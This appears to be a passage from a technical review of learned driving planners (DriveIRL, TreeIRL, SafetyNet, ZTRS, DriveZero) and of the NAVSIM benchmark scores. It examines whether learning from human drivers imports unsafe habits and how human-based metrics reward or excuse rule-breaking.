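Phan-Minh and colleagues ran DriveIRL in 3,000 simulated ten-second scenes, with other vehicles repeating their recorded movements. They compared it with the human drivers and with the intelligent driver model, a standard hand-written formula for following another car.

| Planner | Front collisions | Came within 1.5 m | Comfort (1 is best) | Distance from the human path |
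|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human driver | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.984 | 0 |
| DriveIRL with filter | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.815 | 2.204 |
| DriveIRL without filter | 0.003 | 0.017 | 0.830 | 2.351 |
| Intelligent driver model | 0.005 | 0.019 | 0.898 | 4.478 |

If these are shares of scenes, the filter reduced collisions from about nine to three and tailgating from about 51 scenes to 18. The collision counts are too small to show much, but the drop in tailgating is more convincing.

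The filter also brought the car slightly closer to the human paths. If the scorer had been copying dangerous habits from the drivers, removing dangerous candidates should have moved the car away from those paths. The small shift toward them suggests that the filter was mostly correcting the scorer's own mistakes.

On the Las Vegas Strip, DriveIRL without the filter drove 8.8 miles of an 11-mile route autonomously. The safety driver took over twice because of undesired behaviour and otherwise only where the test rules required it, such as in construction zones. With the filter, DriveIRL drove 6.9 of 8.5 miles autonomously, with no takeovers for undesired behaviour. Even if the filter made no difference, there would be about a 30% chance that both takeovers happened in the unfiltered miles, so these results are very weak evidence about the filter's effect.

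### Four planners in simulation

Tomov and colleagues later ran a much larger comparison of tree search alone, DriveIRL with and without the filter, and TreeIRL. Tree search alone follows the search's first choice and has no scorer. The DriveIRL in these tests is a newer version whose scorer has the same structure and inputs as TreeIRL's, so the main difference between the two is where their candidates come from. (The researchers also tried three other planners, including one trained by self-play in simulation, and dropped them before the road tests.)

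They used two simulators, and in both, other road users repeated their recorded movements. The first, nuPlan, simulates only the planner. They ran it on 7,051 scenes from about 40 hours of human driving in Las Vegas, and looked separately at 134 scenes in which another vehicle appeared abruptly a short distance ahead. The second simulates the car's whole software system and its physics in more detail. For this one, they picked 717 half-minute scenes based on events that had been difficult for the company's cars.

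| Test and measure | Tree search alone | DriveIRL | DriveIRL with filter | TreeIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **7,051 scenes:** collisions | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Progress compared with the human | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Distance from the human path (m) | 3.82 | 3.53 | 3.56 | 3.75 |
| **134 hard cut-ins:** collisions | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| Comfort (1 is best) | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
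| Distance from the human path (m) | 6.60 | 5.50 | 3.30 | 5.28 |
| **717 full-system scenes:** front collisions | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Red-light violations | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Came within 1.5 m of the vehicle ahead | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.19 |

The planners differ little on safety across the full set of scenes, because most of it is ordinary driving. In the hard cut-ins, DriveIRL collided in about 46 scenes without the filter and 21 with it, and the filter moved the car more than two metres closer to the human path. The human drivers had presumably slowed for these cut-ins and the unfiltered scorer did not, so this is again a failure to imitate people rather than a fault copied from them.

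Tomov and colleagues likewise blame imitation learning's weakness in rare, dangerous events. They also criticise DriveIRL's generator because most of its candidate plans brake or accelerate too much for the situation, and the filter sometimes rejects all of them.

TreeIRL's generator has its own weakness in cut-ins, because braking can build up at only 2 m/s³. A car cruising at 10 m/s needs about 21 metres to stop with TreeIRL's hardest braking, compared with 10 metres for the hardest-braking candidate in the original DriveIRL, which slows at a constant 5 m/s². This may be one reason TreeIRL still collided in about 25 of the 134 scenes.

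In the full-system scenes, DriveIRL came within 1.5 metres of the vehicle ahead more often with the filter than without it, even though that distance is the filter's own threshold. The filter removes candidate plans but can't add better ones, and in dense traffic there may have been few good ones left.

### Miles on the road

Tomov and colleagues then drove all four planners on public roads in and around Las Vegas, with a safety driver ready to take over. They report miles per event, and the counts in this table are calculated from those figures.

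| | Tree search alone | DriveIRL | DriveIRL with filter | TreeIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miles driven autonomously | 115.8 | 64.3 | 87.9 | 268.4 |
| Miles per safety takeover | 7.68 | 1.43 | 6.76 | 17.89 |
| Safety takeovers | 15 | 45 | 13 | 15 |
| For the vehicle ahead | 2 | 25 | 1 | 0 |
| For a cut-in | 0 | 12 | 2 | 0 |
| At a traffic light | 6 | 8 | 7 | 4 |
| For other reasons | 7 | 0 | 3 | 11 |
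| Reports of driving too slowly | 0 | 11 | 31 | 2 |

The filter reduced takeovers in the situations its rules cover. Takeovers for vehicles ahead and cut-ins fell from 37 to 3, even though the distance driven was longer. Takeovers at traffic lights, for which the filter has no rule, hardly changed. Reports of slow driving nearly tripled, which fits a rule that requires a two-second gap, since the car has to slow down again when other drivers move into the gap.

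TreeIRL had no takeovers for vehicles ahead or cut-ins, although its scorer also learned from human recordings, so the recordings alone are unlikely to explain DriveIRL's 37 takeovers. The main difference between TreeIRL and tree search alone is the scorer trained on people. Adding it more than doubled the distance between takeovers and reduced collisions in the simulated cut-ins from 0.31 to 0.19. Overall, learning from human drivers seems to have made this planner safer.

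TreeIRL had few takeovers, so its true rates are uncertain. It had 15 in 268 miles, and if takeovers happen independently, the true average could be from 11 to 32 miles between takeovers. It had none for vehicles ahead, but the true rate of those could still be as high as one in about 90 miles. Tomov and colleagues describe TreeIRL's safety as about two orders of magnitude better than DriveIRL's, but this holds only for takeovers involving the vehicle ahead. For all safety takeovers, DriveIRL's rate was about 12.5 times TreeIRL's. Eleven of TreeIRL's 15 takeovers fall outside the three categories the paper reports, so it is unclear what problems led to most of them.

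A takeover also depends on the safety driver's judgement. Tomov and colleagues replayed the takeovers in simulation and found that a substantial number would not have ended in a collision. They argue that takeovers still capture how safe the car feels to a passenger, which is reasonable, but that is different from how often it would crash. If the safety drivers knew which planner was running, they may also have been quicker to distrust one that had already alarmed them.

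The planners also differed in their control software. Both versions of DriveIRL ran with Lab2Car, which turns a planner's path into a set of constraints and calculates a drivable path within them. Tree search alone and TreeIRL ran with a simpler smoother. Tomov and colleagues chose the software that suited each type of planner better, which gave each planner a fair test but makes it harder to tell what caused any difference in performance.

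*Lab2Car* (Heim, Suárez-Ruiz and colleagues, 2024) reports that the software can itself improve the safety of many planners, which would have helped DriveIRL. But in this comparison, Tomov and colleagues did not use its option to take other road users into account. The software was also slower than the smoother. With DriveIRL, it took 73 milliseconds on average and 247 at worst, while the smoother averaged 15. At 15 m/s, the car travels almost 4 metres in 247 milliseconds, which could matter when another vehicle cuts in.

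### Where the speeding came from

All four planners broke the speed limit, though they may not have learned to do so from people. The first row of the table shows a violation score from 0 (none) to 1 (significant), and the second shows the average time above the limit per half-minute scene.

| Simulator | Tree search alone | DriveIRL | DriveIRL with filter | TreeIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuPlan (score) | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
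| Full system (seconds) | 3.81 | 4.39 | 2.07 | 5.01 |

Tree search alone has no scorer trained on human driving, yet it has the worst score of the four in nuPlan. Its hand-written reward is a more likely cause. In a 30 mph zone, a car gets the same reward at 33 mph as at 27 mph, and half of the speed range that earns the bonus is above the limit. A car that aims for the limit and varies slightly above and below it will often speed, if only by 1 mph.

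Adding the scorer reduced speeding in nuPlan, from 0.28 to 0.20, but increased it in the full-system simulator, from 3.81 to 5.01 seconds. If the scorer had learned a strong preference for speeding, it should have increased speeding in both. The two sets of scenes differ, so a weaker preference that appears only on open roads could explain the pattern. The difference in measures could also explain it, because time above the limit doesn't show whether the car was 1 mph over or 15.

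The control software also has a large effect on time spent above the limit. In an earlier set of 605 full-system scenes, DriveIRL spent 4.14 seconds above the limit with Lab2Car and 5.76 with the smoother. That 1.62-second difference is larger than the 1.20-second difference between TreeIRL and tree search alone. Both of those planners used the smoother, so the control software doesn't directly explain the difference between them, but time above the limit can easily change for reasons unrelated to what a scorer has learned.

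DriveIRL is better suited to testing whether a scorer inherits human habits, because its filter has no speed limit and the scorer mainly determines the speed. Its 4.39 seconds above the speed limit could well reflect how people drive, but checking this would require the human drivers' own time above the limit in the same scenes. The scorer probably copied them if they also spent about 4 seconds above it, but not if they spent only half a second. The filter halved DriveIRL's speeding in this simulator despite having no rule against it, probably because keeping a longer gap behind slower traffic gives the car fewer chances to speed.

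### An earlier system and an outside test

*SafetyNet* (Vitelli, Chang and colleagues, 2021) had already combined learned driving with hand-written checks at Woven Planet, a Toyota subsidiary. Its network learned from 300 hours of expert driving and produced a single path, with no scorer to choose between candidates. A fallback layer then checked the path for physical feasibility, likely collisions and four legal violations: running a stop sign, running a red light, failing to give way and leaving the drivable surface. If the path failed, the car took the most similar path that passed, from a set of simple manoeuvres such as keeping its speed or stopping.

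They tested the system in simulation, with other vehicles able to brake for the car. The results are events per 1,000 simulated miles.

| Event | Network alone | With fallback layer |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 91.5 | 4.6 |
| Close calls | 74.5 | 45.0 |
| Uncomfortable braking | 312.8 | 24.2 |
| Falling well behind the human driver | 213.9 | 277.0 |

The 95 percent drop in collisions is much larger than any in the Motional simulations, but "collision" here includes coming within 5 centimetres of the road boundary or a fixed obstacle. Leaving the drivable surface was among the main reasons for using the fallback. The car became safer and slower, as with DriveIRL's filter.

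Vitelli and colleagues also examined why the network failed. It cut corners too closely and treated large vehicles as if they were the size of ordinary cars. Near traffic lights it sometimes failed to yield to oncoming traffic, which they attribute to the artificial shifts they made to the car's position during training. None of these explanations involves bad driving by the experts. Adding more recordings reduced collisions only slowly, as one would expect if the recordings rarely show the situations that matter.

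Some failures got past the checks. In one, the network had driven the car close to the line separating it from oncoming traffic, which the fallback layer did not forbid, when an oncoming vehicle suddenly changed speed. Speeding is not among the four legal violations either, so a speeding habit could pass through SafetyNet as easily as through DriveIRL's filter. During more than 150 miles of driving in San Francisco with safety drivers, the fallback was in control about 7.9 percent of the time. Niendorf and Agon report in *Deploying a Machine-Learned Planner for Autonomous Vehicles in San Francisco* that the company later made its learned planner the default on its test cars in San Francisco and Palo Alto.

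The SafetyNet, DriveIRL and TreeIRL results each come from the company that built the system. In *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, Look (2026) independently compares hand-written planners with a different learned system, UniAD. Look kept UniAD's perception and replaced only its planner with each of sixteen textbook planners. In a photorealistic simulator, nine of them scored higher than the learned planner, and the best raised the driving score from 32.0 to 41.8. UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of these, the best textbook planner completed the route using the same perception, so Look attributes those crashes to UniAD's planner. This supports the view that hand-written planning can prevent some of a learned planner's crashes, but it doesn't show whether the learned planner was copying people or had failed to learn from them.

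None of these tests varied the quality of the human driving. A direct test would be to train the same scorer twice with the same candidates, once on drivers who stay two seconds behind the car ahead and once on drivers who stay one second behind, then compare the gaps the car keeps with the filter on and off.

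## What resemblance to a human driver measures and misses

The tests of DriveIRL and TreeIRL measure how far the car ended up from the human driver's path, as well as collisions and comfort. A small distance shows that the planner drives like the people in the recordings, so the measure is useful for detecting a copied habit. But researchers often treat it as a measure of quality too.

### Distance at the stop sign

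This measure, called L2 error or displacement error, is the straight-line distance between the car's position and the human driver's at each moment, averaged over the path. Suppose a car is 9 metres from a stop line, and the recorded driver rolled over the line at about 2.5 m/s (5.6 mph). The table gives the distance travelled, in metres, by the human and two candidates.

| Path | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s | 4 s | Average distance from the human |
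|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded driver | 4 | 7 | 9.5 | 12.5 | 0 |
| Faster roll | 4.5 | 8 | 11 | 14 | 1.125 |
| Full stop | 4 | 7 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 1.25 |

The full stop matches the human exactly for two seconds and then falls behind. The faster roll never matches the human exactly, and it crosses the line faster than the human did, but its average distance from the human is smaller. The penalty for stopping is larger in longer scenes. If stopping delays the car by three seconds, it will be 30 metres behind once both cars are travelling at 10 m/s.

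The measure can also favour a planner that crashes more often. Phan-Minh and colleagues tested a baseline that follows its lane at constant speed. Its front collision rate was 0.161, compared with 0.005 for the intelligent driver model, a hand-written car-following formula. Yet the baseline stayed closer to the human path, at an average distance of 3.96 compared with 4.48. Training DriveIRL without random shifts to its starting position barely changed this distance (2.289 instead of 2.290) but more than tripled tailgating.

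A low displacement (L2) error is weak evidence of good driving. *NAVSIM* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2024) describes a case from nuScenes, a public driving dataset in which about 75 percent of the scenes are simple straight driving. A small network that received only the car's own motion, with no information about the road or other vehicles, matched the best displacement errors of its time. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) compared 83 planners and found almost no correlation between displacement error and performance in closed-loop simulation, where the planner's own choices determine what it meets next.

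### Safety thresholds taken from people

Safety scores can depend on human behaviour too. DriveIRL's safety score checks that the car does not hit a vehicle in front, leave the road, come within 0.95 seconds of a collision or come within 1.5 metres of the vehicle ahead. Phan-Minh and colleagues set the thresholds by examining expert driving, then adjusted them based on what worked on the Las Vegas Strip. The expert drivers scored 1.000 on safety.

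That perfect score is weak evidence of how safely the experts drove, because a threshold that they often failed would probably have looked too strict. The process didn't guarantee a perfect score, though, since it also produced the comfort thresholds, and the experts scored only 0.984 on comfort.

The checks also allow driving that the experts would presumably never have attempted. A car travelling at 15 m/s, 2 metres behind another at the same speed, passes all four. It isn't closing on the car ahead, so no collision is predicted, and the gap is above the 1.5-metre threshold. DriveIRL's own safety filter would require a gap of about 35 metres at that speed.

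The simulation also favors the human driver because other vehicles repeat the movements they made around that driver. If the human rolled through a stop sign and the planner stops, the recorded car behind may drive into it. Phan-Minh and colleagues count only front collisions for this reason. This excludes rear-end collisions caused by the simulator, but the test then can't show whether unexpected stops would cause them on a real road.

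### Scoring the human driver on NAVSIM

Dauner and colleagues built the NAVSIM benchmark partly to avoid the faults of displacement error. A planner receives sensor data and an instruction to go left, right or straight, and commits to a four-second path. The software simulates the car following that path while other road users repeat their recorded movements. It then calculates the Predictive Driver Model Score (PDMS), named after a rule-based planner:

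$$\text{PDMS} = NC \cdot DAC \cdot \frac{5\,EP + 5\,TTC + 2\,C}{12}$$

The terms all run from 0 to 1:

- $NC$ (no collisions) is 0 if the car causes a collision with another road user, 0.5 if it hits a fixed object, and otherwise 1.
- $DAC$ (drivable area compliance) is 1 if the car stays on the drivable surface and 0 if it doesn't.
- $EP$ (ego progress) is the distance covered along the route, divided by an estimate of how far a car could safely get. The estimate comes from the rule-based planner, and going further earns nothing extra.
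- $TTC$ (time to collision) is 0 if the car, continuing at its current speed and heading, would at any moment be too close in time to a collision, and otherwise 1.
- $C$ (comfort) depends on whether acceleration and jerk stay within set limits.

A plan that collides with a road user or leaves the road scores zero for that scene, regardless of the other terms. The benchmark's score is the average over all scenes, usually given out of 100.

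The recorded human driver scores 94.8. The human gets 100 for collisions, drivable area and time to collision, 99.9 for comfort and 87.5 for progress:

$$1 \cdot 1 \cdot \frac{5(87.5) + 5(100) + 2(99.9)}{12} = 94.8$$

Progress accounts for almost all of the 5.2 points the human loses. The human's safety scores are perfect because of how Dauner and colleagues selected the scenes. They removed every scene in which the human scored below 0.8, to ensure that an acceptable solution existed and to exclude faulty labels, such as badly placed bounding boxes. A human who failed the time-to-collision check could score at most 7/12, or 0.58, and one who hit something or left the road would score less. The filter therefore removed every scene with one of these failures, whether a bad label or bad driving caused it.

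A planner therefore can't beat the human on safety in this test and can gain almost nothing on comfort, so it can score higher only by making more progress. Enough extra progress can even offset collisions. For example, a planner that scores 95 for progress and perfectly on everything else has a PDMS of 97.9. If it then caused a collision in 3 percent of scenes, it would still score about 95.0, slightly above the human. A higher PDMS than the human's doesn't show that a planner is safer.

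PDMS also has no term for stop signs. In the stop-sign example, the faster roll covers 14 metres in four seconds and the full stop covers 8.5 metres. If the rule-based planner also covers 14 metres, the roll scores 1.00 at an empty junction and the stop scores 0.84. Some developers now train scorers directly on PDMS, so a scorer could learn to prefer rolling from the benchmark itself, without any human example.

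### A penalty the human driver can cancel

In the second version of NAVSIM, Cao and colleagues extended the score. The extended version, EPDMS, adds a check for driving in the wrong direction ($DDC$), one for traffic lights ($TLC$) and one for lane keeping ($LK$), and replaces the comfort term with two others ($HC$ and $EC$). Without the filter described below, it is

$$NC \cdot DAC \cdot DDC \cdot TLC \cdot \frac{5\,EP + 5\,TTC + 2\,LK + 2\,HC + 2\,EC}{16}$$

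Cao and colleagues also added a human-reference filter, which cancels a penalty if the recorded driver broke the same rule in the same scene. *CLOVER* (2026), a paper on a planner that ranks candidate paths, gives it as a formula for each term $m$:

$$\text{filter}_m = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } m(\text{human}) = 0 \\ m(\text{planner}) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose a human driver in the dataset runs a red light, so the human's $TLC$ is 0. One planner also runs the light and scores 1 on every other term. Another planner stops, makes half as much progress as the rule-based planner, and scores 1 on everything else.

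| Planner | EPDMS without the filter | EPDMS with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Drives through | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Stops | 0.84 | 0.84 |

If the light really was red, the filter has excused a real violation and ranked it above the correct behaviour. If the light was green and the dataset has the wrong colour, the filter has corrected a false alarm, because driving through was right and the planner that stopped was holding up traffic. The scores are the same in both cases because the formula depends only on the human's zero, whatever its cause. (If the rule-based planner also stopped at the light, both planners would score 1.00 with the filter. Running a real red light would then gain nothing, but it would also cost nothing.)

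Cao and colleagues wanted the filter to account for both labelling errors and sensible rule-breaking, such as a driver briefly entering the opposite lane to get around an obstacle. Without the filter, a planner that passed a parked lorry this way could score zero, while one that waited behind it indefinitely would lose only some of its marks for progress.

The filter ignores how serious each violation was. If the human drifted out of the lane for just over the permitted time, a planner that straddled two lanes for the whole four seconds would be excused. Under the published formula, a partial penalty doesn't trigger the filter, so if the human scores 0.5 for driving in the wrong direction, a planner that does the same is still penalized.

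The human drivers' unfiltered scores give an idea of how often the filter can apply. Song, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DriveCritic*, calculated them for NAVSIM's standard test scenes:

| Term | Human score | Share of scenes the human fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping | 0.87 | 13% |
| Extended comfort ($EC$) | 0.90 | 10% |
| Traffic lights | 0.97 | 3% |
| History comfort ($HC$) | 0.98 | 2% |
| Collisions, drivable area, direction, time to collision | 1.00 | under 1% each |

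The terms in the first four rows can only be 0 or 1, so their averages give the failure rates. The filter could therefore change at least one term in 13 percent of scenes if the failures coincide, and in up to roughly 30 percent if they don't. Trained drivers are unlikely to have run a red light in 3 percent of scenes, so many of the traffic-light failures are probably labelling errors. The benchmark's harder scenes may have different rates.

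Song and colleagues report an unfiltered EPDMS of 0.90 for the human driver. Applying the filter to the human's own path would remove every failure in the table and raise the score to about 0.96. Progress would again account for nearly all the points lost.

Cao and colleagues tested whether their score agrees with closed-loop simulation. The second stage of their method places the car at artificial starting points near where the human ended up and checks how well the planner continues from there. The combined score had a correlation of 0.89 with nuPlan's closed-loop score, compared with 0.83 for a single stage. But the comparison left out traffic lights, lane keeping and extended comfort because nuPlan doesn't support those terms. Human drivers fail these three terms most often, so the correlation provides very little evidence about whether the filter improves the score.

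Published results also differ in how they apply the filter. According to *DriveFuture* (2026), some earlier scores came from code that could still penalise a planner for violations the human had committed. The benchmark's maintainers later corrected the code, so a planner's improvement over an older result may partly reflect that correction. The filter remains in use, and *MORE* (October 2026) calls it the official human-reference filter.

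### Where people lose marks for sensible driving

Song and colleagues examined scenes in which the human driver scored poorly on lane keeping or progress. The lane-keeping check fails a car that stays more than half a metre from the lane centre for over two seconds. Drivers often did this to leave room for a stopped vehicle. They also made less progress than the rule-based planner when something in the scene gave them reason to be careful, so both measures penalised good judgement.

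To measure the disagreement, they built 5,730 pairs of paths, each matching the human's path with an alternative from a fixed library. In the lane-keeping pairs, one path kept to the lane and the other made more progress. In the rest, the progress pairs, the alternative made more progress and was otherwise as good as the human's path by EPDMS. The paper's main author, a sympathetic judge, compared the paths in the 1,166 test pairs and preferred the human's in 91.7 percent of the lane-keeping pairs but only 60.4 percent of the progress pairs.

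EPDMS agreed with this annotator on only 41.4 percent of the test pairs, which is worse than guessing. This figure doesn't measure its general accuracy, because Song and colleagues deliberately looked for pairs it was likely to get wrong. In every progress pair, for example, EPDMS has to score the faster alternative higher.

They then trained a model that takes camera images and a map and picks the better path. Its choice matched the annotator's on 76.0 percent of the pairs, but always choosing the human's path would have matched on 912 of the 1,166, or 78.2 percent. The model's input didn't identify the human's path, but the model may have learned to recognise one, especially as the training labels for the lane-keeping pairs always favoured the human. Testing whether it uses the scene to judge the paths would require pairs in which the human's path is the worse one.

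Song and colleagues acknowledge that relying on a single annotator is a weakness, but their examples still show that fixed rules can penalise good driving. Rewarding resemblance to a human driver would help in those scenes but do harm at the stop sign, where they note that EPDMS may favour an aggressive path that ignores the sign.

### Whether a car that drives like a person is safer to meet

Other road users also have reason to want a car to drive like a person, because that is how they expect it to drive. Someone following a car towards an empty junction may expect it to roll through the stop sign, and may hit it if it stops. Liu and He (2025), in *Modeling Human-Like Car-Following Behavior*, argue that human-like driving makes a vehicle easier for others to understand, predict and accept. *The Missing Link in Automated Vehicle Safety*, a policy brief from the UC Irvine Institute of Transportation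 Studies, says that automated cars that brake much earlier or later than people could leave other drivers unable to stop safely at junctions.

Evidence from real traffic is less favourable to this argument. In October 2026, Yueying Chu, Peng Liu, Ying Gao and Zhigang Xu published a study in *Communications Engineering* on how automated cars and human drivers follow one another. As Jeremy Lott reported in The Epoch Times, they found that automated cars followed more safely and smoothly than human drivers. People driving behind automated cars travelled more slowly but left shorter gaps. Automated cars also left more room in front, and other drivers cut into it more often.

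The researchers' best explanation for the short gaps is that automated cars vary their speed less, so the drivers behind feel comfortable getting closer. If so, people took more risks around the automated cars because those cars were more predictable than human drivers, and the short gaps are weaker support for resemblance than they first appear. *Beyond behavioural change*, a study of data from Lyft's automated cars, also found shorter gaps behind them and identified steady, uniform driving as important.

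A shorter gap behind a steady car isn't necessarily more dangerous, because the follower has to react to sudden braking less often. But when the car does brake hard, the follower has less room. We need crash data to weigh these effects against each other. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same areas and years. Per mile, Waymo's cars were in 68 percent fewer crashes of the kind people would report to the police. They hit another vehicle from behind 91 percent less often, and other vehicles hit them from behind 40 percent less often.

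So even if people follow Waymo's cars more closely, they don't run into them more often than they run into each other. The comparison is somewhat uncertain because the researchers had to judge from written descriptions which Waymo crashes a person would have reported, and it covers only one company. The smaller reduction in being hit is unsurprising, because avoiding those crashes depends partly on the driver behind. Surprising behaviour by Waymo's cars may cause some of the remaining crashes, but the figures don't show how many.

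A car can also be predictable without copying human faults. At the stop sign, it could brake early and gently, giving the driver behind time to respond, and still stop completely. L2 error would penalise both the early braking and the stop if the recorded driver did neither. A better test of predictability would measure how hard the following driver has to brake. This would require simulated drivers who can be surprised, which existing benchmarks don't provide. In the first version of NAVSIM, other vehicles repeat their recorded movements. In the second, they follow the intelligent driver model, which doesn't include a driver's expectation that the car ahead will roll through the stop sign.

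## Scorers trained with less human driving or none

If a planner's faults come from the people it copied, training it on something other than their driving should remove those faults. Several teams have tried this since 2024, mostly to raise benchmark scores. Some trained the same planner with and without the human path as its target, which shows fairly directly what the human data contributes.

### Rule-based marks alongside the human path

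*Hydra-MDP* (2024) introduced this approach. DriveIRL's scorer learns only which candidate lies nearest the human path, and Hydra-MDP adds other targets to that one. During training, a program simulates the candidates and scores each one on criteria such as collisions, staying on the road and progress. Separate outputs of the network learn to predict these scores. When driving, the planner combines the predicted scores with the imitation score and chooses the candidate with the highest total.

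*Zero-Human Demonstration End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Trajectory Scorer* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2025) lists results for Hydra-MDP++, the successor to Hydra-MDP, and for TransFuser, a planner that only imitates. With the same image network, TransFuser left the drivable area in about 10 percent of NAVSIM's standard test scenes and Hydra-MDP++ in 2.5 percent, though Hydra-MDP++ had a lower progress score, 83.1 against 87.1. The two planners differ in other ways, so the marks Hydra-MDP++ was trained on may not explain all of the improvement. Still, people hardly ever drive off the road, so TransFuser can't have learned to do it from them, and a mark for staying on the road is an obvious remedy.

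Rao and colleagues also keep the human path but add better ones. They bend and stretch the recorded path in each scene, simulate every variant against the recorded traffic, and keep up to 32 that score at least 95 on PDMS, NAVSIM's rule-based score out of 100. The generator then learns to produce both the human path and these variants. Small changes to the path matter a great deal, since 49 percent of the simulated variants scored 100 and 34 percent scored zero.

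In 55 percent of the scenes that kept any variants, at least one variant outscored the human driver. Using the variants as extra targets, with everything else fixed, raised the planner's PDMS from 93.78 to 94.42. Showing the scorer stored variants, including failed ones, did not improve PDMS, which went from 94.53 to 94.42. Rao and colleagues trained each version once and reported the checkpoint that scored best on the test itself, so the 0.1 drop is not meaningful and the 0.6 gain is modest.

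They also compared the scorer's picks with the best candidates available. In their best version trained only on real scenes, before a later refinement step, the best of the 64 candidates averaged 99.75, but the candidate the scorer picked averaged 94.76. The generator offered a plan that was nearly perfect by the benchmark's standard, but the scorer often didn't pick it.

### Dropping the human path

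The planner that Li and colleagues built, called ZTRS, has no human target at all. It chooses among 16,384 fixed four-second paths. For every training scene, a program calculates each path's EPDMS, the extended version of NAVSIM's score, without the filter that excuses violations the human also committed. Training then maximises the average mark the planner can expect:

$$J = \sum_{a} \pi(a)\,\Psi(a)$$

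Here $\pi(a)$ is the probability the network gives candidate $a$, and $\Psi(a)$ is the candidate's mark, minus a penalty if it would make the car change plans abruptly. If $\pi$ is the softmax of the candidates' scores $r_a$, as in DriveIRL, the slope with respect to one score is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial r_a} = \pi(a)\left(\Psi(a) - \bar\Psi\right)$$

where $\bar\Psi$ is the average mark weighted by the current probabilities. Training therefore raises the score of every candidate that beats the average and lowers the rest. In DriveIRL, a scene raises only the score of the candidate nearest the human path.

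Li and colleagues compared this with other targets on the standard test scenes. All figures are out of 100.

| Training target | EPDMS | No collisions | On the road | Progress | Consistency between plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human path | 86.2 | 98.5 | 98.7 | 88.5 | 80.5 |
| The single best-marked candidate | 76.7 | 96.6 | 96.8 | 88.3 | 18.5 |
| Marks of all candidates | 84.2 | 97.5 | 99.2 | 89.3 | 53.8 |
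| Marks of all candidates, with the penalty for changing plans | 85.3 | 97.8 | 99.4 | 84.1 | 77.2 |

The human path gave the best overall result and the fewest collisions. The test may partly explain this advantage, because it applies the human-reference filter and so favours a planner that breaks the same rules as the driver. The second row shows that a human path also provides consistency, since a driver usually sticks with a plan. Many candidates get nearly the same high score, so the best one can change from moment to moment, and a planner that learns to copy it keeps switching plans.

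On NAVSIM's harder scenes the order reversed, with ZTRS scoring 45.5 and a similar planner trained on human paths scoring 41.7. ZTRS stayed on the road more often, kept to its lane better and changed plans less in the artificial continuations of these scenes, but it avoided collisions about equally well and made less progress. It also reached 45.5 only when Li and colleagues let it choose from half of its candidates. With all 16,384, which worked better on the standard scenes, it scored 43.4.

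ZTRS still depends partly on human driving. Li and colleagues got the 16,384 paths by grouping similar paths from nuPlan, a collection of recorded driving. The scorer isn't given the path the driver took, but it can choose only among paths that resemble ones people drove.

### A simulated driver as teacher

He, Hu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *DriveZero*, replaced the human driver with a simulated one. Their team at Xiaomi first trained a "teacher" by reinforcement learning, starting from random behaviour, in as many as 196,608 simulated scenes at once. The teacher knows the exact positions of other road users. The reward for each of the 110 steps in a run is

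$$R = P + (1-E)\left(B + \frac{q_1 q_2 \cdots q_6}{110}\right)$$

Here $P$ holds the penalties for collisions and for leaving the road, and $E$ is 1 if such an event ends the run and otherwise 0. The bonus $B$ is 0.5 when the car first reaches its destination and otherwise 0. The values $q_1$ to $q_6$, each between 0 and 1, cover lane crossing, distance from the lane centre, the kerb, comfort, time to collision and speeding. Because these values are multiplied, a comfortable ride can't make up for speeding.

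A second network, the student, sees only camera images. It generates 64 candidates, and training moves the one nearest the teacher's path closer to it. A separate scorer learns to predict the components of PDMS for each candidate. Swapping the target while keeping the rest of the student fixed gave these results on the standard test scenes:

| Path the student learned from | PDMS |
|---|---|
| Human driver | 93.92 |
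| Teacher | 93.61 |
| Teacher, with added destinations | 94.41 |

The student did slightly worse when the teacher's paths replaced the human driver's. It improved only when the researchers also added the teacher's paths to other destinations from the same starting point, which no recording can provide. The benefit therefore seems to come from having more examples per scene, and the experiment gives no evidence that the human paths were bad.

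With additional simulated scenes, a larger version of the student scored 95.3, above the human driver's 94.8. The whole lead came from progress, where the student scored 92.5 and the human 87.5. Its collision, road and time-to-collision scores were all lower than the human's.

The teacher also outscored the recorded drivers in nuPlan's closed-loop simulation. On the largest set of scenes, it scored 95.16 and the human recordings scored 93.53 when other vehicles repeated their recorded movements. When the other vehicles could react, the scores were 94.25 and 80.32. The second comparison is unfair to the human drivers, because a replayed recording can't respond to traffic that behaves differently.

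### Self-play, and half an hour of human driving

In self-play, copies of the same learning driver control several or all of the cars in a simulation, so the traffic improves along with the driver. Gigaflow, a 2025 system by Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, used this method without any human demonstrations. According to Cornelisse and colleagues, it needed nine separately tuned reward terms and random variation in the simulation to drive naturally and cautiously.

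Tomov and colleagues at Motional built their own version of Gigaflow to compare with TreeIRL. It scored 0.38 out of 1 for comfort and left the road area in 11 percent of scenes. This is weak evidence against the original Gigaflow, because a rebuild's performance depends on its reward terms, simulator and amount of training, and any of the nine reward terms could be set badly. A company also has more reason to perfect its own planner than a rival's.

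Published scores suggest that the rebuild fell short of the original. *DriveZero* lists Gigaflow at 93.8 out of 100 on nuPlan scenes with reacting traffic. A planner that left the road in 11 percent of those scenes could score at most 89, because nuPlan gives such scenes zero. Motional tested on different scenes, so the comparison is rough. The Xiaomi team also tried a form of self-play in which the teacher controlled up to ten other vehicles. The average score over six nuPlan tests was 93.11 with self-play and 93.01 without it. Self-play can evidently produce a competent driver, but another team may not succeed with it on the first attempt.

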